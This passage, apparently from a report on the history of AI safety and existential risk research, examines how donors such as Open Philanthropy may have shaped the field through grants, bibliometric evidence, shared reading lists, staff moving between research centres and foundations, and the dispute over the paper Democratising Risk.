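The centres' publication lists show what their staff wrote, but not how it compared with other work at the time. Bibliometric studies, which count and map publications, cover thousands of authors, most of whom never worked at a centre. Several teams have published such studies of global catastrophic risk and AI safety since 2025. None was designed to measure donors' influence, so their evidence on that question is indirect.

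### Ten clusters of work on global catastrophe

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024 for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search returned 3,437 results. They linked documents that cite the same works, giving less weight to a shared reference if many other documents also cite it. Software sorted the linked documents into clusters, and the researchers removed irrelevant material, such as papers that use "existential risk" to mean a threat to a single patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

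Half of the clusters concern particular dangers: AI, climate change, pandemics, emerging biotechnology, and the loss of food supplies after a disaster. The others are more general and cover the field's founding texts, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, and transhumanism. The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's output and climate change for slightly less, and nearly all the other clusters discuss AI to some extent.

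Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and ecosystem collapse hardly appears. Yet in an earlier count cited by Jehn and colleagues, 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library were about nuclear war. They suggest that specialists on nuclear war never needed the phrase "existential risk" because they had their own field decades before anyone used it. AI accounts for a quarter only of the papers that use two phrases, both of which Bostrom helped to popularise. Its share of all research on global disasters must therefore be much smaller.

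Authors in the United States and Britain produced around 60% of the publications, and most of the rest came from other rich countries. About three-quarters of the authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. Many of the most prolific authors have worked at CSER, FHI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

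Jehn and colleagues could not calculate the four organisations' share of the literature, because OpenAlex generally records an author's university but not the centre or department within it. A paper from FHI therefore counts as a paper from Oxford. They mention economics, climate modelling, agriculture, psychology and philosophy, but do not count papers by discipline. No journal serves the whole field. *Futures* is prominent only among the founding texts, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

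The cluster on food is the clearest example of how a few people can establish a topic. It began around 2015, and a small group wrote most of it. Several of them are now among the most prolific authors in the literature. Only 150 documents are published in the field each year, so a donor who paid the salaries of five productive researchers could create a visible new topic.

Jehn and colleagues say almost nothing about funding in their review. They attribute the emphasis on AI to the field's history, since many early scholars were particularly interested in it, and do not consider money as an alternative explanation. Open Philanthropy supported their research. Of the nine authors, three were at CSER, two at ALLFED and one at PIBBSS, a research organisation concerned with AI safety, so mostly insiders decided which clusters were relevant. However, they were willing to criticise the field. Luke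 Kemp of CSER had co-written *Democratising Risk*, and in the review he and his colleagues criticise the field for neglecting other dangers and employing so few women.

### AI's share before and after the large grants

The review also allows a crude test, which Jehn and colleagues did not carry out, of whether the large AI grants of 2015 to 2018 shifted this literature towards AI. If they did, AI's share of the literature should have risen in the following years, but it apparently did not. Jehn and colleagues report that the proportions have stayed fairly similar since about 2010, apart from a steady fall in work on governance, a burst of papers on pandemics in 2020 and the arrival of the food cluster. They also remark that attention to AI has intensified, but they may mean that authors in other clusters discuss it more.

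This is evidence against the idea that donors drew large numbers of existential risk scholars away from climate change and into AI, but it is weak for three reasons. First, the early figures are small. A quarter of the output was two or three documents in 2010, compared with nearly forty in 2023. Second, AI's share might have fallen without the grants, as new topics arrived. Third, much of the AI research that donors paid for uses neither search phrase. The paper that introduced CHAI's assistance game, for instance, mentions the long-term future of AI only in passing. If grants moved researchers into such technical work, the review would miss the change.

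In 2020 the number of papers on pandemics rose while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size, probably because researchers switched subjects. They can evidently do this within a year when events give them a reason, so a grant did not necessarily cause a new topic that appears soon after it.

### AI safety looks broad or narrow depending on the search

AI safety is harder to define for a search because people disagree about what belongs in it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also show that people in the field often speak as if it were mainly about catastrophes caused by future systems. Donors who worry about existential risk have probably funded a small part of AI safety under the broad definition and a much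 larger part under the narrow one.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) review the breadth of peer-reviewed work on AI safety. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected by citation to eleven influential ones. After reading the results, they kept 383 of 2,783 papers and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, as when a system misclassifies an image because it is corrupted. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

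Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and much wider than existential risk. Their search made this result likely, though, because it included "robust", the standard word for a system that copes with noisy data. They also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted before peer review), where one would expect to find more about existential risk. The eleven influential papers have the opposite effect. At least three are by Stuart Russell and co-authors, including the research priorities document on which the Future of Life Institute based its 2015 project call.

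Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a different method for a larger sample in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and similar questions about systems already in use. For AI ethics, they took every paper from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no such conference, so they started with their earlier collection and added papers from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers, including CHAI, MIRI and GovAI, the governance group that had left FHI. If the new sample includes all 383 of the earlier papers, nearly four-fifths of the safety papers came from those 35 sources.

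In this sample, AI safety looks more like the field that donors describe. Words about catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers, and concerns about AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another appear mostly there. Injustice, facial recognition and people's inability to challenge automated decisions appear only in the ethics papers. But an organisation gets onto a list of prominent laboratories partly because it had the money to hire people and publish, so using this sample to show that donor-funded centres dominate AI safety would be circular.

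### Safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart

Different donors paid for existential risk research at Oxford and Berkeley and for work on justice and misinformation at Harvard and MIT. If this money helped to separate AI safety from AI ethics, one would expect few people to work in both. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in the two fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

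Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two categories.

The concentration shown by the second figure is mostly a feature of academic networks in general, in which a few people have a great many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was but randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains. A better sign of separation is that 16.9% of safety and ethics authors can reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, though this gap is modest. In addition, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists, whether in one paper or in separate ones, which does not suggest two entirely separate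 communities.

The ethics and safety papers seem more isolated from each other than the people who wrote them are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two, and 32, mostly from ethics, attacked the other field.

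The scores for the unusual papers are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers rated a subset themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's, and the agreement improved after they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their own ratings. Someone who studies corrupted images also has little reason to discuss racial injustice, so disengagement is not a sign of hostility or of a donor's wishes. The two fields overlap most often on value alignment, where a technique for teaching a machine people's preferences raises the question of whose preferences it should learn.

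Roytburg and Miller list separate funding, conferences and university departments among the things that keep the fields apart, but they have no data on grants. Separate conferences and departments could produce the same pattern without separate funding. Cambridge's CFI took money for both kinds of work, so different donors do not always fund different researchers.

### What the databases miss

All these studies depend on what researchers choose to publish formally. Much work on advanced AI appears only on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and Jehn and colleagues cite an attempt to collect it all which found that only a small fraction had gone through conventional academic channels. University researchers need journal or conference papers to get jobs, while staff at a nonprofit can just post their results online. Publication data therefore probably exaggerate the universities' share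 of the field and undercount the nonprofits that the same donors supported.

Network analysis can also leave out published work. About half of the documents in the catastrophic risk search shared too few references with the rest to join the main network, sometimes because their reference lists were missing from OpenAlex. Jehn and colleagues checked these documents by hand and restored the important ones, including *Democratising Risk*, the best-known critique of the field's dependence on a few donors.

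Citation counts have a different bias, since they favour earlier work. The most cited works on catastrophic risk include Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Later authors cite the first two partly for their definitions, whether or not they share Bostrom's priorities. *Superintelligence* appeared just before FHI began to receive large sums for AI, and *The Precipice* appeared afterwards, but the 2002 paper is older than the institute, so its citations cannot measure the effect of any grant to FHI.

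### How such data could test a donor's influence

One test of a large grant's influence would compare how a centre's topics changed after the award with how those of similar scholars elsewhere changed over the same period. The comparison group is needed because AI was advancing the whole time. Suppose the share of papers about AI rose from 20% to 50% at the centre and from 10% to 25% among the other scholars. The centre's share grew by 30 percentage points and the others' by 15, so the estimated effect of the grant is 15 points. This estimate is fair only if the two shares would otherwise have grown by the same amount, which their trends before the award can help to assess. The dates of first drafts would be better than publication dates, since a philosophy paper can take years to appear.

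Separating existing staff from new hires would help show how a grant moved a centre's research towards AI. If existing staff kept their subjects and the new hires wrote about AI, the grant worked through hiring. If existing staff switched to AI, the grant's conditions or a wish to please the funder become more likely explanations.

Another test would compare funded authors with similar unfunded ones. The 2015 project call would suit this well because most of its applicants were unsuccessful. Those who narrowly missed out were probably much like those who narrowly succeeded. If the winners went on to write far more about AI safety, the money made a difference. If both groups wrote about it equally often, either they would have done the work anyway or the prospect of a grant had drawn them all to the subject. Comparing them with similar researchers who never applied would help to distinguish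 these two explanations.

None of these studies makes either comparison. The closest, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares researchers by type of employer. It covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five AI companies. The companies' researchers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and academics had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Topics therefore vary with the type of employer. But the university sample leaves out Oxford and Cambridge and combines CHAI's papers with the rest of Berkeley's, so the study cannot separate one donor's influence from another's.

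The grants' influence is hard to test properly because funders seldom publish the names of applicants they turned down, and it is often unclear which grant paid for which paper. Acknowledgements help, but in some papers, such as the one on the assistance game, they list several organisations without showing whether any of them affected the choice of subject.

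## How people and ideas moved between the centres and the foundations

Studies of the community around the centres give some idea of how researchers came to a subject and who persuaded donors that it was worth funding. So do the careers of people who worked at a centre and later gave out a foundation's grants. Counts of papers show little about either question.

### A community with its own reading list

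In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge, including what its members read, which methods they accept and whose judgement they trust. The team traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and argued that the people interested in these ideas had merged into one community.

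In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that her team began its research by looking at the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried supported effective altruist causes through the fund until his exchange collapsed in November 2022. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for research standards, describes the team's study as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

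Ahmed and colleagues identified four mechanisms that hold the community together and spread its ideas. The first is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company while still reading the community's research. The second is forecasting, which attaches dates and probabilities to worries about future machines so that people can debate them. The third is research papers, many of which appear on forums without peer review, so others can build on them within days. The fourth is prize competitions, in which a sponsor sets a question and pays for the best answers, much like a small call for project proposals.

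Only the prizes give a funder direct control over the question. The student in the example has absorbed the community's priorities before anyone offers a grant, partly from a book written at FHI. Ahmed told Overthink that newcomers mostly came from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and that they read the same few books. Besides *Superintelligence*, Ahmed named Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Bostrom and Ord both worked at FHI, so the centre helped shape the thinking of the people donors later paid.

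The team observed the reading list, the forums and the disciplines, but inferred that these amount to a single coherent community. Starting from the Future Fund's list made that conclusion more likely, because people who share a funder probably have other connections, while a literary scholar at CFI would be unlikely to appear on the list. The fund also operated for only about a year, long after FHI had turned to AI, so the study is better evidence of how the community grew and kept its members than of who first chose its questions.

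Ahmed is also a critic of the community and called the public release of ChatGPT a "marketing stunt". The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors had a similar outlook. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), they thought that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish. These views matter more when assessing the study's judgement that the community's influence is out of proportion to its evidence than when assessing its description of the four mechanisms, which anyone can check against the forums.

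### From mailing lists to a philanthropic sector

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and organisations that try to prevent AI catastrophes, traces the sector further back, to MIRI and FHI. MIRI began in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of machines as capable as people. It changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that such machines could do great harm. Bostrom had discussed related subjects with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*, which draws on their ideas as well as FHI's. Part of FHI's agenda thus came from fellow enthusiasts outside the university rather than from a donor.

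Campos and Schiff describe a culture that formed in layers, beginning with transhumanism. From the late 2000s, much of transhumanism developed into rationalism, a movement centred on the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason more systematically and like to put numbers on their beliefs. Effective altruism then became dominant as its donors arrived. According to Campos and Schiff, power shifted in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI to people who thought AI safety was a more tractable problem and expected AI to improve gradually. They name Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, as leaders of this second group.

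By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field. Campos and Schiff think the importance of this money is "difficult to overstate" and that it let the foundation express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. The total and the recipients are on record, but the effect on what recipients thought is an inference from the size of the sums. Campos and Schiff do not compare funded researchers with unfunded ones, and they call for interviews and historical research. Their dates also need checking, since they put FHI's founding in 2003 instead of 2005 and the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2013 instead of 2014.

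They make a more original comparison with the movements on climate change and animal welfare. Campaigners in those movements presented their causes early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat or joining a protest. The founders of the AI movement presented theirs mainly as a technical problem, so the movement needed researchers more than members. It came to rely on a few rich donors, a weakness that Bankman-Fried's fall exposed.

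Environmental groups can measure their success by water quality or carbon dioxide emissions, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant has prevented. Campos and Schiff argue that grantmakers must instead rely on indirect signs, and that which signs they choose depends on how they think AI will develop. Foundations therefore need a theory before they can choose between applicants, and in the early years they had few sources for one besides FHI and MIRI.

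### The charge of a near-monoculture

In 2023, as governments and companies were turning to the field of AI safety for advice, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short critique by Lazar and Nelson of the field's growing influence. They argued that the field's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions about AI, which needed a "sociotechnical" approach that studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. Campos and Schiff quote them as calling AI safety a "near-monoculture" and attribute the problem partly to the influence of rationalism.

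Lazar and Nelson noted that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. These events show that the field was gaining influence, but the charge that its members were alike rests on the writers' knowledge of the field.

Later evidence supports part of this. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which asked experts in AI safety and AI ethics about research on people, found that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue interviews, surveys and similar methods, and collaborated less often across disciplines. The main reasons were unfamiliarity with the methods and incompatible ideas of what counts as good evidence. Both seem to come more from a computer science education than from donors' wishes, though donors who prefer to fund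 computer scientists would strengthen them.

Members of the community disagree about strategy. Some believe that OpenAI and Anthropic make AI safer than it would otherwise be, while others blame them for speeding up a dangerous race. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant helped the company accelerate AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would soon have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation some say over safety. Both sides agreed that the grant should be judged by the risk of catastrophe, and both reasoned about what would have happened without it. "Near-monoculture" fairly describes these shared premises but not the conclusions, and it hardly applies to CFI or to much of CSER.

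### Researchers who became grantmakers

Some of the shared premises reached the foundations through people who had worked at the centres. Nick Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to his biographical page, *About Me*. He then investigated the foundation's largest grants to FHI. Open Philanthropy names him as the investigator of the 2017 grant, and he had the same role in the larger 2018 grant. He also investigated GPI's first grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*.

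In Open Philanthropy's published case for its 2017 grant to FHI, Beckstead described *Superintelligence* as the best strategic analysis so far of the risks of advanced AI. He hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output, and he counted "values aligned with effective altruism" among the strengths of FHI's researchers. Open Philanthropy did not mention on that page that Beckstead had worked at FHI, although his biography was public elsewhere.

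He was also critical of FHI. Besides the weaknesses in supervision and technical knowledge that the foundation published, he noted that Bostrom himself had done much of FHI's most valuable work. Bostrom already had funding and gave junior staff little guidance, so each additional pound might achieve much less than the last. An outsider would have found this hard to learn from FHI's publications.

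While he worked at Open Philanthropy, Beckstead also sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, another recipient of its money (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Nick Beckstead*). In November 2021 he left to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation and run its Future Fund. This put a former FHI researcher in charge of the fund from which Ahmed and colleagues began their study. He and the rest of the fund's team resigned a year later, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Nick Beckstead*.

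Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired in 2012 to work on AI safety, made a similar move. By the time he gave the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), he was the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of that subject. After he left, the foundation gave him $175,000 to summarise existing work on AI alignment and help junior researchers contribute to it. Beckstead investigated the grant. A second grant for the same amount followed in 2022.

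Andrew Snyder-Beattie spent five years at FHI, first as a programme manager and later as director of research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. His work there included developing the institute's biosecurity programme. He now leads biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, which has been renamed Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie* credits him with directing more than $200 million in grants, about ten times what the foundation gave FHI in total. The foundation had paid for FHI's first biosecurity specialist before it hired Snyder-Beattie, so it partly funded the development of some of the expertise it now uses to assess other organisations' proposals.

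Less prominent cases include the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who was a research assistant at FHI before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2018, where he studied how quickly AI might improve. According to Longview's *Ben Stewart*, Stewart did freelance research for FHI, won an Open Philanthropy prize for suggesting new causes, became a fellow at the foundation and is now an AI programme officer at another funder. His career suggests that prizes can help foundations find future grantmakers as well as ideas.

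People also moved in the other direction. Helen Toner, for example, went from Open Philanthropy to CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, now runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, which lets him choose projects in the funder's place.

These careers show that former centre staff made important decisions about grants, including grants to their old colleagues. But the examples were chosen because they fit, so they don't show what proportion of the foundation's staff came from the centres. A complete list of its programme officers and their previous employers would be better evidence.

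### Scholars' concepts as funding rules

FHI wanted to influence funders. Sandberg lists the stages of building a field as convincing others that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organisations and, if all goes well, "helping to direct funding and interest". By this standard, FHI succeeded when a foundation came to share its priorities.

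Some of FHI's vocabulary became part of the funders' rules. FHI's 2008 conference and book on global catastrophic risks helped establish that phrase as the name of a field. Open Philanthropy later used it as the title of a division of its grants and as a threshold. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains the foundation's interest in AI by saying that misuse, accidents or harmful effects on society could plausibly reach "the level of global catastrophic risks".

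A writer can use "global catastrophic risk" to group dangers that seem worth comparing, and readers can object that lesser harms deserve more attention. But once a funder uses the term to decide which proposals belong in its programme, someone who studies unfair hiring software would have to show that the harm could be global and catastrophic, or look for money elsewhere.

FHI's own term, "macrostrategy", reached a foundation more directly. In 2018 Open Philanthropy listed macrostrategy as one of the three kinds of work that its grant to the institute would support. The foundation was describing FHI's work in FHI's words, which is weaker evidence that it had adopted the idea itself.

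People can also use the same words but have different aims. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) describes AI safety as a "boundary object", a loosely defined idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. His examples are a White House document that included discrimination under safety and a Californian bill that was mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. A donor and a scholar who both support AI safety may have different problems in mind, so their shared vocabulary doesn't prove that one has persuaded the other.

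Over time the foundation also became a source of ideas. In 2021 Karnofsky, who was helping to run the foundation, published a series on his own blog about why this could be the most important century in history. Coefficient Giving includes the series in its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. Scholars who read it were reading a possible funder's opinions, whether or not he meant them as guidance.

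### Who was steering whom?

Beckstead had worked at FHI before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, and he recommended the 2017 grant largely because he admired what the institute was already doing. The foundation's preferences were partly FHI's own, so the grant is better evidence that scholars had persuaded the foundation than that it had redirected their work. FHI's case therefore doesn't fit the simple story of donors steering scholars, which requires the two to want different things and the grant to move the scholars towards what the donor wants.

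A centre could persuade a funder without gaining its power. Open Philanthropy could refuse to fund FHI, and FHI had no comparable power over it. Researchers who became grantmakers could also change their minds, or find that the foundation's donors and managers wanted something else.

The influence probably mattered most for people outside the circle. A young philosopher who applied to Open Philanthropy would find that its programmes used Bostrom's concepts and that one of his former colleagues assessed proposals. If that applicant adjusted a project to fit, it would be because of the donor's money, but the ideas they adjusted it to would have come from other scholars.

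Critics regard this circulation as worse than ordinary steering by donors. Cremer and Kemp, for example, object to the concentration of money and authority in a small group. Separate donors and scholars can notice each other's mistakes, but when the same group proposes, judges and funds the research, a doubtful premise can go unchallenged at every stage. Even if everyone is honest and careful, a centre might overestimate one kind of risk, and a former member might take that estimate to a foundation, which then pays more people to study the risk. Their papers make the subject look better established, and the foundation treats the larger literature as a reason to give more.

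Open Philanthropy recognised some of the danger. In 2019 it was using a panel of staff and trusted outside advisers to set the size of several large grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member divided a fixed budget among the applicants, and the foundation averaged their allocations. If one member of five wanted to give an institute $1 million and the others nothing, the institute would receive $200,000, whereas under a majority vote it would have received nothing. The panel set the amounts of GPI's 2020 grant, two grants totalling £1.3 million for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, and $776,271 for an office that FHI and GPI would share with the Centre for Effective Altruism and another effective altruist organisation.

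Averaging the members' judgements reduces the effect of one person's friendships or blind spots, but it can't correct an error they all share. Open Philanthropy called them "a small set of close-in people", and admitted that it was not giving the grant recipients as much oversight and vetting as it would have liked. It also said that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the recipients. Those donors' money may have looked like independent support for the centres when it partly reflected Open Philanthropy's judgement. The foundation disbanded the panel in February 2022 and gave its work to two staff teams.

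### A field with few qualified judges

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that in a new field almost everyone competent to judge a proposal knows the applicants. Campos and Schiff point out that the early funders of AI safety had no established courses, credentials or records of success to go by. When they wrote, at most a few dozen people worked in some promising areas, and foundations struggled to hire grantmakers with advanced technical skills. Excluding everyone with a connection could have left the decisions to people who did not understand the work. Beckstead's remarks about FHI's supervision illustrate what an insider could contribute.

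According to Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, its grant investigators are often closely tied to the funders and recipients in their areas. The policy requires them to disclose previous employers and mentors as well as relatives and close friends. The foundation may then inform the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The policy has changed over time, so it isn't clear which of these rules applied to the grants of 2017 and 2018.

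Qualified reviewers were scarce, but how scarce depended on who counted as qualified. The European Research Council, for example, found reviewers for Bostrom's UnPrEDICT project. Nuclear strategists, safety engineers and scholars of AI ethics could have assessed parts of FHI's work, though many would have rejected some of its premises. A funder that wanted only reviewers who accepted those premises would have had fewer to choose from.

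The defence was also stronger in 2014 than it is now. In a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected to give about $1 billion that year to reduce catastrophic risks, and that "our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding". Yet for most of the posts it wanted general research skill and good judgement rather than deep technical expertise. Many people with no link to the centres have those qualities, although an advertisement on that forum will mostly reach people already in the community. Coefficient Giving also said that new grantmakers, each responsible on average for at least $10 million a year, could help to create whole subfields, define the priority projects and find founders to lead them, as well as choose between applications.

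## Did dependence on donors discourage criticism?

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field. When Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that senior colleagues had tried to stop the paper because they were afraid of offending donors. Researchers seldom speak so directly in public about anticipation, in which people adjust their work to what they think a funder wants.

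### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists hold that in at least some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the long-run future. Together these ideas make a technologically advanced future with enormous numbers of happy beings seem vastly more important than the present. Cremer and Kemp claim that the field's most widely read texts rely heavily on these ideas, not that everyone in the field accepts all of them.

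Cremer and Kemp mainly object that the standard definition of existential risk contains these values. In 2002 Bostrom defined it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he explained that humanity falls short of this potential, and so suffers an existential catastrophe, if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By this definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years but made no major technological progress, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would reject the comparison.

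Toby Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, does not specify what that potential is. Ord proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then reflect at length on what kind of future they want. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, because nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what it is. They concede that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, so work on that can begin at once. They expect much more disagreement beyond extinction.

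The definition also affects which dangers researchers study. If extinction would mean the loss of trillions of future lives, a speculative danger that might kill everyone outranks a well-understood one that would kill a great many. Cremer and Kemp think this helps explain why the field puts AI above climate change. Nobody can rule out a scenario in which AI causes extinction, whereas the evidence on climate limits the scenarios people can propose. They would prefer to ask how much any process adds to the overall danger, including through society's weak points and people's responses. For instance, spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet does not look catastrophic in itself, but if a war destroyed the spraying system, the warming it had masked would return very quickly.

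Cremer and Kemp recommend that scholars separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want ordinary citizens to deliberate on the field's policy proposals, since few people share its values. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

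### The role of money in the argument

Cremer and Kemp write much less about donors than about definitions in their paper. They list some of the field's largest gifts in a note, observe that millionaires and billionaires often advise the centres they fund, and write that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders". Their example is Karnofsky's series on the most important century. They do not compare funded scholars with unfunded ones or trace any change in a centre's work to a grant.

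The definition is older than FHI, so the institute's donors cannot have supplied it, but they may have kept it dominant by paying people who already accepted it. As a sign of that dominance, Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 together had 1,046 citations in May 2021, while a rival framework published in 2018 had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's first paper did have sixteen more years to collect citations.

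### Objections to the paper

Readers on the forum complained that the paper covered too much. It moves from expected value theory to democracy, surveillance and the history of technology. One commenter thought that in several places Cremer and Kemp had asserted objections to the approach without arguing for them. Cremer replied that the issues were connected and that the field's key texts were just as broad.

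A more serious objection was that the paper left out the defenders' replies. Cremer and Kemp ask why "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, would be more feasible than a ban. Critics said there were well-known answers and that more than 20 reviewers could have supplied them. They also pointed out that future generations cannot vote or sit in a citizens' assembly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to protect them by democratic means. Cremer answered that the policy had little peer-reviewed support for something so influential, and that nobody expected the field's orthodox papers to rebut every possible counterargument.

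Some commenters accused the pair of misreading Bostrom. He presents extreme surveillance as one of the few ways to survive, but only if new technology makes civilisation as fragile as his vulnerable world hypothesis supposes. He says he is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and discusses the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer defended the criticism by saying that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that readers might act on the paper. That worry is fair, but it does not make the description accurate. The 2024 chapter still says that Bostrom's hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance".

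Cremer and Kemp warn that expected value calculations invite fanaticism about tiny chances of enormous gains. Defenders of the approach had a good answer to this criticism too, since philosophers sympathetic to longtermism, including those at GPI, had drawn attention to the problem themselves.

These objections weaken the paper as a survey of the debate much more than they weaken its argument about definitions. A defender can say that any ranking of disasters involves values, but Cremer and Kemp accept this and ask only that scholars state their values openly.

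### What Cremer and Kemp said had happened

According to *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine profile, the German weekly *Stern* used Cremer's story to introduce its readers to effective altruism in 2017, when she was 22. She was therefore not a hostile outsider to the movement.

In the forum post, Cremer and Kemp describe the published text as version 28. They had chosen about half of the reviewers for their likely scepticism. Many of the effective altruists who read it engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others said that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it certainly wasn't dominant, and then tried to prevent publication. These were often senior scholars, who said in private that people who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."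 They said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

The post does not identify these scholars or describe how they tried to prevent publication, which could have involved anything from a worried email to a threat. Cremer and Kemp had little obvious to gain by inventing the story, but they were reporting other people's motives, and a reviewer who thought the paper poor might have mentioned funding as one reason among several. Some commenters later suggested that the hostility was due to the involvement of Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism who had worked with Kemp on a very early draft. The post did not disclose this. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had since completely rewritten the paper, and that the reviewers she described did not know Torres had been involved.

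Cremer said that she and Kemp had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing, and that her own experience of people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was concerned about people who had some say over junior researchers' jobs and money, and who behaved as though the foundation would punish criticism. On her account, their behaviour could discourage a paper without the foundation knowing that it existed.

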